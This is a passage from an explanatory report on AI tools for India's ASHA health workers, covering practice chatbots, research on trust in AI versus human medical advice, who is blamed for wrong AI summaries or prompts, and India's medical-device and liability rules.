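A chatbot also has privacy problems, because many households share one phone and a father may ask why his daughter is looking up periods. Disha Didi also often gave wrong answers because girls used many different words for menstruation. Ipas added human counsellors who replied by chat, but the girls were often offline by the time an answer came, so it switched to a live helpline open from 7 am to 7 pm. Girls can look up facts on the chatbot without telling anyone, and call the helpline to speak to a person from outside their village.

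### Rehearsal, preparation and reminders

AI could also help ASHAs counsel better without itself speaking to the women. In the last part of the Rajasthan study, each ASHA tried a chatbot that used GPT-4o to play a woman with the same worries as the caller. Connection problems disrupted four of the 20 sessions. Of the 16 ASHAs who finished, 14 said something favourable about its realism or ease of use. They tried it only once, with the researchers watching, so their comments are not evidence that it improves counselling.

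Two of the ASHAs wanted to take the chatbot into homes and play its voice, that of a fictional woman, to relatives who would not agree. One said the recording "will make them listen, make them understand". The same ASHA had described keeping a private phone line open for women, which suggests that even a thoughtful counsellor may see a practice tool as a way to apply pressure. Two other ASHAs wanted to ask the chatbot for clinical information, although the researchers had not tested its clinical safety.

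Sehgal and colleagues propose using such a chatbot only for rehearsal. After each practice call, it would describe what happened, for example that the caller mentioned her mother-in-law and the ASHA went back to health risks. It would not score the ASHA on whether the caller agreed. Some practice callers should firmly refuse, so that the ASHA learns to accept the decision and remain open to later questions.

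Such practice may help. Sehgal and colleagues cite a South African programme that gave lay HIV counsellors role-play, feedback on recordings of their sessions and refresher training over 12 months. Counsellors who completed it improved their technical skills in Motivational Interviewing, but they had far more support than a chatbot would provide. A trial for ASHAs could repeat the unannounced calls some months later and count how often the ASHAs ask what the caller wants.

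Getting ASHAs to use the tool may be harder than building it. Of the 20 ASHAs, 19 had heard of ASHA Saheli, a WhatsApp chatbot (Sehgal and colleagues cite the ASHABot study for it), but none had used it in the previous month. Some blamed their workload or the cost of data. The proposed training would therefore use ordinary phone calls, five minutes a day for a week or two, and pay ASHAs for each call.

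A simpler use of AI is to help ASHAs prepare for visits. An ASHA could check how long recovery from sterilisation takes, how Antara affects periods and how to take Chhaya, a weekly contraceptive pill. One ASHA had forgotten the details of Chhaya after recommending it. The answers should come from approved guidance, and a printed card could supply most of them.

Reminders about contraception need more care than reminders to weigh a newborn. If a woman has refused contraception, an app that automatically sends the ASHA back every two weeks puts pressure on her. The app should schedule another conversation only if the woman asked for one, and the reminder should not mention the subject in case someone else sees the phone. A more useful prompt, shown before the visit, would remind the ASHA to ask the woman what she wants before offering any advice.

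## Whether people trust digital or human health advice

Two of the ASHAs who tried the practice chatbot wanted to play its voice to relatives who would not agree with them. They seem to have expected a family to take a recording more seriously than an ASHA the family had known for years. Whether they were right depends partly on what "trust" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### Three meanings of trust

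*Stated trust* is how reliable people say a source is. *Following* is acting on a source's advice. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

People can follow advice without much trust. For *Exploring Gender-Sensitive Serious Games for Nutrition Communication*, Kurniasari, Ismail and colleagues (2026) spoke to 42 people on the Indonesian island of Madura. One, a 19-year-old bride-to-be, usually follows her mother-in-law's advice about food in pregnancy. She sometimes finds this unfair but hesitates to disagree.

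Stated trust is the easiest of the three to measure, and it tends to be high among health workers who try new tools. *Spotlighting healthcare frontline workers´ perceptions on artificial intelligence across the globe* (Lima, Trocoli-couto and colleagues, 2025) pooled comments from 191 workers in early projects that used generative AI. Evaluators classed 75.4 per cent of the comments as enthusiastic and 3.0 per cent as sceptical. But the projects collected these comments from their own users, and a health worker can be enthusiastic about a tool without being able to tell when it is wrong.

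It takes two numbers to describe appropriate reliance. Let a be the share of correct advice that a person follows, and b the share of wrong advice that she follows. If a source is right in a share p of cases, the share in which she makes the right choice is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

On clear questions, the ASHAs who judged mock-up chatbot answers followed 85 per cent of the correct ones and 59 per cent of the wrong ones. If they did the same with a source that was right half the time, they would choose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they followed every answer. But with a source that was right 97 per cent of the time, roughly ASHABot's rate in its pilot, they would choose correctly only 84 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent if they followed every answer. Following every answer gives better results once the source is right more than about 73 per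 cent of the time.

Making workers more sceptical of a good tool could therefore do harm unless they also get better at recognising its mistakes. However, the formula gives every mistake the same weight, and one wrong dose can matter more than many ignored reminders.

### The same words under different labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested how much the source of medical advice matters to people by keeping the advice the same and changing who they believed had written it. Participants read four short exchanges between a patient and a digital health service, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, acid reflux and agoraphobia. A third were told that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and AI had worked together. ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted all the replies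 and a doctor had edited and checked them, so only the third description was true.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. People who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28) and less empathetic (d = 0.27) than people who saw the doctor label. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

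d = (average with doctor label − average with AI label) ÷ standard deviation

An effect of 0.28 is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the doctor group would give a higher reliability rating than one from the AI group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. When the label mentioned a doctor alongside the AI, people rated the advice as low as when it mentioned only the AI. The labels had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand.

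A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, had similar results. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (d of at least 0.31). But when Reis and colleagues offered them a link to the supposed service, 18.5 per cent of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3 per cent of the doctor group and 22.9 per cent of the combined group, differences that could be due to chance. People may save a link only out of curiosity, so this is weak evidence of whether they would follow the service's advice.

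The label may matter less in daily life because many users of a real service would probably never notice it, whereas the second experiment excluded 137 people who misremembered it.

### Wrong answers without a label

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, instead hid the source of the answers and varied their quality. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers as high in 56 per cent of cases and low in 44 per cent.

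About 100 people then guessed who had written each answer, and another group of about 100 rated the answers without knowing the source. Each person saw ten answers.

| | Doctor's answer | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed the source correctly | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
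| Would seek medical care, out of 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People identified the source of the answers no better than chance, yet they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Perceived validity differed by only eight percentage points between the more and less accurate AI answers, and the differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

But not all the low-accuracy answers were dangerous. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Some of the doctors' answers on HealthTap also had typing errors and garbled sentences, which made them easy to beat. Models newer than GPT-3 make fewer mistakes, but their answers are at least as fluent, so patients may find the remaining mistakes just as hard to notice.

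### Why the two findings are compatible

Reis and colleagues found that people rate advice lower when they think it comes from AI, while Shekar and colleagues found that people like AI advice when they don't know its source. The experiments changed different things, so both findings can be true. A patient may prefer a chatbot's clear paragraph to a doctor's hasty one, but think less of it after learning that AI wrote it.

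Shekar and colleagues also tested labels on another 100 people. The labels generally made little difference, but people trusted the more accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. With only about 33 people for each label, the test could easily have missed effects as small as those Reis and colleagues found.

Professionals seem to have the same bias. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at guessing the source of psychological advice, but gave higher ratings to the answers they believed an expert had written. In a small additional test by Shekar and colleagues, doctors who knew the source rated AI answers lower than doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know the source rated the two about the same.

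The content of health advice may affect trust more than its source. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice modestly more credible when they thought it came from a licensed nurse rather than AI, but whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more, particularly when the risk was high. This is a problem in health care because good advice is often counterintuitive. A family that believes a feverish baby should drink less may reject the correct advice whether a nurse or a chatbot gives it.

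An AI label therefore does little to protect people from AI errors, because it makes them slightly more doubtful of every answer, right or wrong. If a label lowered the share of correct advice that ASHAs follow from 85 to 80 per cent and the share of wrong advice from 59 to 54 per cent, ASHAs would be no better at telling correct advice from wrong. People still have a right to know when advice comes from a machine, but a programme should not count a label as a safety check.

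### A good model in untrained hands

Even people who trust a model may not get the right answer from it. Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) ran a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent.

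In at least 60 of every 100 scenarios, then, the right answer was lost in the exchange between the person and the model. Some people may have left out an important symptom. Others may have received the right answer but overlooked it or chosen a different one from a list. The causes can't be separated using these two figures alone, but each cause needs a different remedy. Better questions from the model would help people who leave out symptoms, and clearer replies would help people who overlook the answer.

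*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* focuses on the stage before a model has a clear account of the patient's case. Developers usually test models on well-organised case descriptions, but a real patient may begin with "I feel strange" and not know what else to mention. Doctors get the missing information by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

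An ASHA could help in the same way. She can ask how often the baby has fed, look at his colour and type both into the model, while a frightened mother might type only that he is sleepy. The models in the Rwandan study did well when health workers gave them complete descriptions of their cases. Nobody in Bean and colleagues' comparison had a health worker beside them, so a useful next trial would give the same scenarios to three groups: people with a model, people with a health worker, and people with both.

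### How ASHAs came to believe ASHABot

The ASHAs who used ASHABot in Rajasthan decided how far to trust it over several weeks. Ramjee and colleagues report that the ASHAs began by asking questions they already knew the answers to. When they were unsure of a reply, some checked it with an ANM, a doctor, a handbook or the internet. They kept finding that the chatbot was right, so they checked less. One ASHA visiting an anaemic pregnant woman asked the chatbot what the woman should eat and passed on its answer straight away.

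It is sensible for an ASHA to judge ASHABot by asking it questions she can already answer. But her training covers most of those questions, and ASHABot draws on the same training material. She would learn little about how the chatbot handles an unusual illness or a conflict between two official documents.

The chatbot's "I don't know" replies also helped to win the ASHAs' trust, because they showed that it did not answer every question. It is reasonable to prefer such a source to one that always answers. But ASHABot gave this reply when it found no answer in its documents, and an answer it did find could be out of date or wrong for the patient. Someone who has seen several of these replies may wrongly conclude that the answers it does give are always correct.

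The same replies made some ASHAs more careful, because the transcripts in them showed that the chatbot sometimes misheard. One ASHA who normally spoke her questions asked her ANM instead of the chatbot which vaccine to give, because a misunderstanding could lead her to give the wrong one. This was appropriate reliance, since she had seen a specific weakness in the chatbot and avoided using it when a mistake would be serious.

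ASHAs trusted ASHABot partly because of its link to the government. Its welcome messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry, and one ASHA reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct". ASHAs also knew that ANMs could be wrong. One had reported an ANM to a doctor for giving a deworming tablet to a woman who was three months pregnant, although women usually get it in the sixth month.

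ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot if it and their ANM disagreed. Their actual behaviour was less clear. Only one ASHA reported the chatbot contradicting what she already knew. This happened twice, and she rejected its answer both times. One answer was about when to take iron tablets, and her ANM agreed with her. The other listed helping victims of violence to get medical care, counselling and legal aid among an ASHA's duties. She thought her job covered only health and took the matter no further. According to Ramjee and colleagues, the chatbot was right both times, so the harm in these cases came from trusting it too little.

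The interviews probably overstate how much ASHAs in general trust the chatbot. The team interviewed only the 18 ASHAs, out of 20, who had asked it at least ten questions, and both interviewers belonged to the team that built it. A short training session had warned the ASHAs that the chatbot could make mistakes, but some still relied on it too much.

### Questions that ASHAs would not ask a supervisor

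An ASHA may prefer a chatbot because she doesn't want a person to know that she asked. Some ASHAs told Ramjee and colleagues that supervisors had scolded them for not knowing something basic. Older ASHAs were embarrassed to ask younger ANMs, and one ANM did complain of "silly questions" from women with years of experience. An ASHA who fears that reaction may guess instead, which puts the patient at risk. A chatbot no more accurate than an ANM could therefore still improve care by answering questions that ASHAs would otherwise not ask.

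Sexual health is even harder to raise. One ASHA asked the chatbot about white discharge, itching and burning because she could not speak openly about them to a male doctor. But she also typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it, because she thought the man who had introduced her to the chatbot was writing the replies. Another ASHA believed a woman was answering, because she heard a female voice. Others suspected the non-profit behind the chatbot was monitoring their questions, as it had monitored their use of other apps.

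Their suspicion was partly correct. The team kept the chat logs from supervisors, but it regularly read the questions and answers to check the chatbot's safety. The chatbot also forwarded questions it could not answer to ANMs, along with the recording if the ASHA had spoken. An ASHA could therefore ask freely in the mistaken belief that no ANM would see her question, and an ANM who knew her might recognise her voice. A chatbot should explain in its first message, and again when someone raises a sensitive subject, who can read the conversation and whether they can see the user's name.

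Developers often give a chatbot a character to make it seem approachable. ASHABot's display name included the words "ASHA Saheli", meaning a female friend of ASHAs. Disha Didi, the chatbot for girls, has a profile picture of a young woman in a salwar kameez with her hair in a braid, which IDR describes as a way to build trust. Such a character may well make it easier for a shy girl to ask about her period, but it does not affect whether the answer is correct, and it may lead her to think a real woman is replying.

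Regular checks give users a better reason to trust a chatbot. ARMMAN, the non-profit that runs mMitra, has chatbots for ANMs and for pregnant women in 31 districts. IDR reports that medical experts reviewed the first 500 questions and now review 5 per cent each month. ARMMAN could tell users how many of the reviewed answers were wrong, which would be far more useful to an ANM than a friendly picture.

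### Workers' answers with and without ChatGPT

Patients may trust a health worker's advice more if AI helps her write it. In March 2024, 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos each answered the same 15 questions about pregnancy, newborns, family planning and sexually transmitted infections, first without AI and then again with ChatGPT-3.5 (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*). Eight women compared 128 pairs of answers without knowing which had involved AI.

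| Who wrote the answers | Trusted the ChatGPT-aided answer more | Found it more caring |
|---|---|---|
| Community health extension workers | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Nurses | 54.9% | 51.8% |
| Doctors | 58.1% | 51.8% |
| All | 60.0% | 57.6% |

ChatGPT made the most difference to the workers with the least training. The preference for their aided answers was statistically significant on both measures, while the differences for nurses were not significant on either. This is plausible because a health worker who already writes full, clear answers has less to gain. A panel of four clinicians also rated the aided answers higher on average, including for accuracy and safety, so some of the extra trust was probably deserved.

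All 1,024 comparisons came from the same eight women, so the study is much smaller than it appears. Six had degrees, all spoke fluent English, and all were members of the digital health company that ran the study. A woman with little schooling might react differently, especially because the AI-aided answers were 60 per cent longer and used more complex language. The workers always answered without AI first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

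The health workers' own opinions are a reason for caution. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement that they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. The median was 1 for community health extension workers and 2.5 for both doctors and nurses. The community health extension workers, whose answers improved most, reported the least disagreement. ChatGPT may have given them little to disagree with, but they may also have missed errors that a doctor would notice.

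### Trust in people who live nearby

The Lagos study compared two pieces of writing, which is different from choosing between a neighbour and a phone. In Madura, people told Kurniasari and colleagues that familiarity matters a great deal. One woman said that "people trust information more when it comes from someone they know directly", such as a midwife or a health cadre, a local worker much like an ASHA. A cadre thought people trusted her because she came regularly and spoke in ways they understood.

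People in the study saw AI as a possible addition to health workers rather than a replacement. One mother doubted that AI could fully replace them because people still need direct explanations. These views are reasonable, but the study was mainly about ideas for nutrition games, and participants were not choosing between advice from a working AI tool and advice from their midwife. People who have never used a good chatbot can't easily predict whether they would trust one.

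Familiar people can also give wrong advice. Several mothers in Madura had heard from relatives that eggs cause fever or "internal heat" in children. A midwife told one mother that this was untrue, but the mother's family still forbade eggs. Mothers depended on the people around them for childcare and money, so following a midwife's advice could start an argument at home. They would face the same difficulty if the advice came from a chatbot.

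People in Madura also named different authorities. Mothers mentioned midwives and doctors, while a religious leader said people trust religious leaders most. A public health officer agreed with him, and a cadre said families listen more when a religious leader supports a message. That support can help good advice spread, but a religious leader has no medical training to help him notice a bad recommendation from an app.

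In India, caste can decide whether a family listens to an ASHA. An ASHA in Uttar Pradesh said that families would have kept her out if she had been from a lower caste, which has nothing to do with her skill. A phone service has no visible caste, and a woman who has been humiliated by a health worker may prefer it for that reason. But if she can use the service only on an ASHA's phone, she still depends on the ASHA being willing to enter her house.

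Privacy concerns can also make people less willing to confide in a health worker they know. A woman who suffers violence at home may fear that the ASHA will tell her husband's relatives or carelessly mention it to other villagers. None of these studies measured how often health workers repeat what families tell them, so it is unclear whether confiding in a health worker or using a phone carries the greater privacy risk. Some women will face both risks because their husbands check their phones.

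None of the studies described here let households choose between a health worker and a machine, which would provide the most useful evidence. Patients in the Penda trial were about equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had AI, but all of them saw a clinician. A better study could randomly assign families to get advice from their usual ASHA, from an automated call, or from the ASHA reading an app's answer aloud. Researchers could record what each family did as well as what it thought of the advice. To test appropriate reliance safely, they could put a harmless mistake in some of the advice, such as the wrong day for a clinic session, and correct it before anyone made the journey. The study should report results separately by caste and by whether the woman has her own phone.

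### Borrowed trust

When an ASHA reads out an app's answer, the family may trust the answer because they know her, and trust her more because the app's answer matches her advice. Two women in one Rajasthan village feared that the Antara injection would make them permanently infertile. Their ASHA asked ASHABot, which replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and that the injection did not cause infertility. She explained this to the women that evening and showed them the reply on her phone. Both came for the injection the next morning.

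The answer corrected the women's false belief. But the ASHA's account of the reply does not mention that fertility can take several months to return after the last injection, which would matter to a woman who wanted another child soon. The women could not easily have known that anything was missing. They trusted the ASHA, who trusted the chatbot, partly because it had the government's name on it. Neither the ASHA nor the government's name added an independent check of that particular answer, even though three sources seemed to agree on it.

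If a community health extension worker in Lagos sends a patient a thorough, caring answer that ChatGPT helped write, the patient may assume the worker knows all of it herself. At the next visit, without her phone, the worker may not be able to answer a simple follow-up question. The patient may then doubt her earlier advice, including the parts that were right.

People may think somewhat less of a health worker when they learn that she uses AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician, and some of them learned that the physician used AI. The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when the physician used it. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32. Ratings were lower even when the physician used AI only for administration. Villagers may see an ASHA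 differently, because people expect a doctor to know the answer already, while an ASHA with a government app may seem better equipped than one without it. The women who came for their injections were apparently not put off.

The larger harm comes when the advice is wrong. Suppose an ASHA passes on ten answers from an app each week, or about 500 a year, and 3 per cent are wrong. She will give wrong advice 15 times a year. If families notice only one in five of these errors, three families will learn that she misled them, and they will probably tell their neighbours. Even if the developer can correct the answer overnight, the ASHA has to go back to the same houses. A family that no longer believes her about contraception may also ignore her when she says a newborn needs to go to hospital.

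An ASHA can limit the damage by saying where an answer came from and what she knows herself. For a routine question, she might say that the app gives this as the government's advice and that it matches her training. If she can't judge the answer, she should say so and offer to ring the ANM. Reis and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that a human would make the decisions. An ASHA can honestly give that assurance only if she has the time and knowledge to decide, and permission to overrule the app.

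## Who answers for a wrong summary or prompt

A family that stops trusting an app's advice will complain to the ASHA, because she is the only person in the system they have met. Whether she should answer for the mistake depends on what she could have known and what she could have changed. The two hypothetical errors below both concern the two-kilo baby from the first section.

### A summary without the poor feeding

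On day 3 the mother mentions that her baby has hardly fed since the night before. The ASHA tells her to offer the breast every two hours, finishes weighing the baby and goes on to the next house. The scribe on her phone drafts a note with the weight, the temperature and the advice, but leaves out the poor feeding. That evening she approves it along with nine other notes. The next morning the ANM reads about a small, warm baby whose mother was advised on feeding, and sees no reason to phone. Three days later the family takes the baby to hospital, limp and seriously infected.

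| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often its notes drop danger signs | Made feeding a compulsory field | Little, as the family has never heard of it |
| Non-profit running the programme | That ASHAs approve notes in batches | Changed the routine or paid for checking time | Little |
| Health department | Whether anyone had tested the notes on newborn visits | Delayed the launch | Some, if the press takes an interest |
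| ASHA | That the baby was feeding badly | Referred the baby, or corrected the note | Most |
| ANM | Only what the note contained | Phoned to ask | Some |
| Hospital doctor | The feeding history, three days late | Reported the case | None |

The ASHA deserves part of the blame. Poor feeding is a danger sign in a newborn, and she could have referred the baby without any summary. But health systems back up the ASHA with an ANM because a woman with a few weeks of training will sometimes misjudge a case, and the omission undermined that second check without the ANM knowing. The software may also drop the same symptom from hundreds of notes, whereas the ASHA made her mistake once. In tests of AI notes, serious omissions were more common than serious fabrications.

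An inquiry would probably miss the software's part in this, because the surviving document is a tidy note that the ASHA approved. If the ASHA admits that the mother mentioned the feeding, she incriminates herself, so her safest answer is that the mother never did. That answer also clears the developer and leaves the mother to blame.

### A prompt to wait

Suppose the ASHA visits on day 5, finds the baby sleepy and slow to feed, and enters both correctly in an app. The app replies that small babies sleep a lot and that she should weigh him again on day 7. She is uneasy but waits, and the baby gets worse.

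In this example, the fault began long before the visit, when a programmer turned the national rule on weight gain into an alert and treated weight as the only ground for referral. A doctor who reviewed the alert could have caught this, and so could the department, which had left conflicting instructions in circulation. The ANM could not object because the alert went only to the ASHA's phone. The ASHA could in theory ignore it, but both following it and ignoring it carried risks for her.

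| | The baby is ill | The baby is well |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | She failed to refer a sick newborn | Nobody thinks about it again |
| She refers him anyway | He gets care, and the bad prompt goes unnoticed unless she reports it | The family loses a day's wages, and someone asks why she ignored the app |

An ASHA may decide that "the app told me to wait" would be a better defence than "I ignored the app". The way a department treats workers who override a prompt therefore affects how many of the software's errors they catch. If it questions every override but never asks why a worker followed a prompt, ASHAs will catch fewer errors, even if they know what a sick baby looks like.

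### ANMs who would not answer on the record

Fear of blame already affects how health workers use these tools. It was one reason ANMs ignored most of the questions that ASHABot sent them. Some did not want a record of what they didn't know. One told Ramjee and colleagues, "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer". Most ANMs skipped questions they couldn't answer instead of saying so.

The same ANM declined to say how long a pregnant woman can safely walk, because the answer depends on the pregnancy and a wrong one could do harm. That was good clinical judgement, but the ASHA who asked received no answer or explanation. The system passed ANMs' answers to ASHAs anonymously, but this did not remove the ANMs' fear. Some assumed that someone was using their replies to evaluate them, so they sent as many as they could.

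By contrast, a few ANMs thought the chatbot reduced their personal liability because it combined several nurses' answers into one. This may encourage them to reply, but it also means no single nurse vouches for the advice. Ramjee and colleagues leave open who is accountable for the chatbot's mistakes.

The ANMs also got little of the feedback that accountability can bring. The chatbot thanked them for every message, even when they answered wrongly or said they did not know. They wanted to know whether their answers were right and, if not, what the correct answers were. A programme could tell them privately and keep the results out of their appraisals.

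### A mistake confessed to a chatbot

The ASHA who mixed up the vaccines of two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, told ASHABot about her mistake, and it reassured her. She said in her interview that some questions stay in her mind because she does not ask ANMs or doctors about them.

India gives babies much the same vaccines at 10 and 14 weeks, so the mix-up may well have done little harm. She also had good reasons to keep it quiet. ASHAs had been scolded for much less, and vaccinating is normally the ANM's job, so admitting the mix-up could have led people to ask why she was doing it.

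But when a worker admits a mistake only to a machine, the health system can't act on it. Nobody corrects the two babies' vaccination records, which may now be wrong. The parents don't learn what happened, so they don't know to watch for a reaction. The ANM has no reason to run the next session differently. The research team may have seen the message, but it kept the chats from supervisors, and passing this one on could have taught ASHAs not to admit mistakes at all.

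Reports matter because one worker sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose a faulty prompt delays care for one newborn in 200. An ASHA who serves 1,000 people sees roughly 20 births a year, so she would see such a delay about once in ten years and would probably blame bad luck. A district with 2,000 ASHAs would have 200 such cases a year, or about four a week. Even if ASHAs reported only one in ten, someone reading the reports would have 20 similar cases within a year.

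A chatbot could help an ASHA report what she confesses to it. It could give her the clinical advice, explain that the babies' records need correcting, and offer to send an account to a safety team without her name. It would send the account only if she agreed. If a child is in danger, the chatbot should tell her to phone a doctor at once, and connect the call if it can.

### The moral crumple zone

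Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator may end up in this role by accident or by design.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. A valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission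 described problems throughout the plant's management and design, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Much like those operators, the ANM in the first hypothetical error made a reasonable decision based on a display that left out the fact she needed.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, which people do badly. A health department that asks an ASHA to approve hundreds of mostly correct notes is giving her a similar job.

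### How well the idea fits ASHAs

ASHAs' pay closely fits Elish's description. In Karnataka, an ASHA can lose her incentive payment because an upload failed, without anyone deciding that she did anything wrong.

An ASHA's official status as a volunteer makes this worse. A department can end her work or withhold her incentives with much less procedure than it needs to remove an ANM from a government post, which normally requires a formal inquiry. An ASHA also has little money for a lawyer and lives among the people who blame her.

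The idea fits less well where an ASHA has real control. Elish's operators had to rely on their instruments, but an ASHA can look at the baby. In the first error, she heard about the poor feeding and could have acted on it, so calling her a crumple zone would excuse too much. In the second, she entered the right facts and got bad advice from a tool her department had told her to use. Blaming her would be much less fair, unless the baby's condition was so plainly serious that her basic training should have led her to override any app.

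Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. Sometimes no one is blamed, as with the ANMs' combined answers. Alhumaidi and Alharbi call such gaps "accountability vacuums" and want the nurse to remain the decision-maker. This formally assigns responsibility, but a department has to first give the nurse time to check the software and the power to change it. Otherwise, naming her as the decision-maker creates the arrangement that Elish warns about.

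### Which tools count as medical devices

India has regulated software as a medical device since 2020, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026). The binding texts are the Drugs and Cosmetics Act 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules 2017. The national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), explains how it applies them to software in its *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026). CDSCO issued the final version on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). The document carries a notice that it is for public awareness, not legal use, so a court would look to the Act and the Rules.

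Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or monitoring disease, but not if it only stores, formats or transmits information or is solely for training. An alert about whether to refer a sick newborn is fairly clearly a device. Summaries are harder to classify. A developer can describe its scribe as a tool for formatting notes, although the scribe also determines which symptoms the ANM will see. None of CDSCO's eleven examples of regulated software is a summariser. The developer's labels and advertising help establish the intended purpose, so a company that promotes its notes as a way to spot sick babies would struggle to deny a medical one.

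If a chatbot such as ASHABot only teaches ASHAs about vaccines, its developer could claim the exemption for training. But that claim looks weak when the chatbot tells an ASHA what to do about two particular babies.

The Rules sort devices into four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). CDSCO suggests classifying software that works without medical hardware by considering together how serious the condition is and how much weight the software's output carries.

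| Condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A | A |

The prompt to wait would probably belong in class C because newborns are fragile, an infection can kill within hours, and the prompt steers the next step. Although a developer might argue for a lower class by calling the condition serious rather than critical, CDSCO notes that it may treat a serious condition as critical if the users have no clinical qualification and no specialist to support them. An ASHA on a home visit largely fits that description.

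A licence imposes duties that are directly relevant to both errors. The manufacturer must keep a history of software versions, get approval for changes that affect safety, and monitor the tool in use. It must report a suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days of learning of it, and tell the regulator immediately if it has reason to believe the product is unsafe. A recall can include uninstalling the software from users' phones.

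The 15 days start only when the company learns of the event. It may never learn of the first error, because the ASHA has a reason to keep quiet and the ANM sees nothing wrong. The monitoring could also miss omissions. CDSCO asks manufacturers to watch for "hallucinations", which it defines as false or fabricated data, and a missing symptom is neither. But the same document lists "absent data" among the causes of harm that a manufacturer has to manage, so a careful company would count omissions as well.

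### Compensation and personal data

Device rules can take a bad product off the market, but they don't compensate a family for its loss. The Consumer Protection Act 2019 allows claims against the maker, seller or service provider of a defective product, including for a faulty design or a missing warning. A claim over an ASHA's app is uncertain for two reasons. The Act defines a product as an article, goods or substance in gaseous, liquid or solid form, which fits a weighing scale much better than software. The Act also protects consumers who pay, and families pay nothing for an ASHA's visit. They could face the same obstacle as patients in government hospitals that treat everyone free, whose care the Supreme Court held in 1995 to be outside the previous Consumer Protection Act.

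The maker has a further defence if an employer bought the product for use at work and received the proper warnings. A developer could therefore warn the health department that the product's notes omit symptoms, and the warning might never reach the ASHA. A court would have to decide whether this defence works when the department insists that she is not its employee.

Under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data remains responsible when a contractor processes them. If the data are likely to inform a decision about a person, the organisation must make sure they are complete, accurate and consistent. A note that omits the poor feeding is incomplete, and the ANM relies on it to decide whether to make a referral. But fines under the Act go to the government, and the Act gives the family no compensation. Most of these duties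 start in May 2027 under the rules that the government notified in November 2025.

### Guidance that does not bind

The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) recommends allocating liability case by case, according to whether the developer, the deployer, the application service provider or the user caused the harm. Decisions would be based on compliance with safety, security and transparency standards. The list of parties is sensible, and it makes clear that the user is not the only one who may be liable. But a company can produce certificates to show that it complied, and an ASHA has none, so a test based on compliance could easily favour the party with better paperwork.

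The strategy also proposes strict oversight for clinical decision support and minimal compliance requirements for administrative tools. This would give vendors a reason to call a summariser administrative, even though an omission from a summary can delay a referral just as a bad prompt can. It would be better to classify tools by whether health workers use their output to make decisions about patients.

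The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare describes the strategy as a guiding framework, not a mandate, and India's states are responsible for health. The government's Press Information Bureau reports that the ministry released the strategy at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. By then, the government's telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, had already used AI to suggest possible diagnoses in more than 282 million consultations since April 2023.

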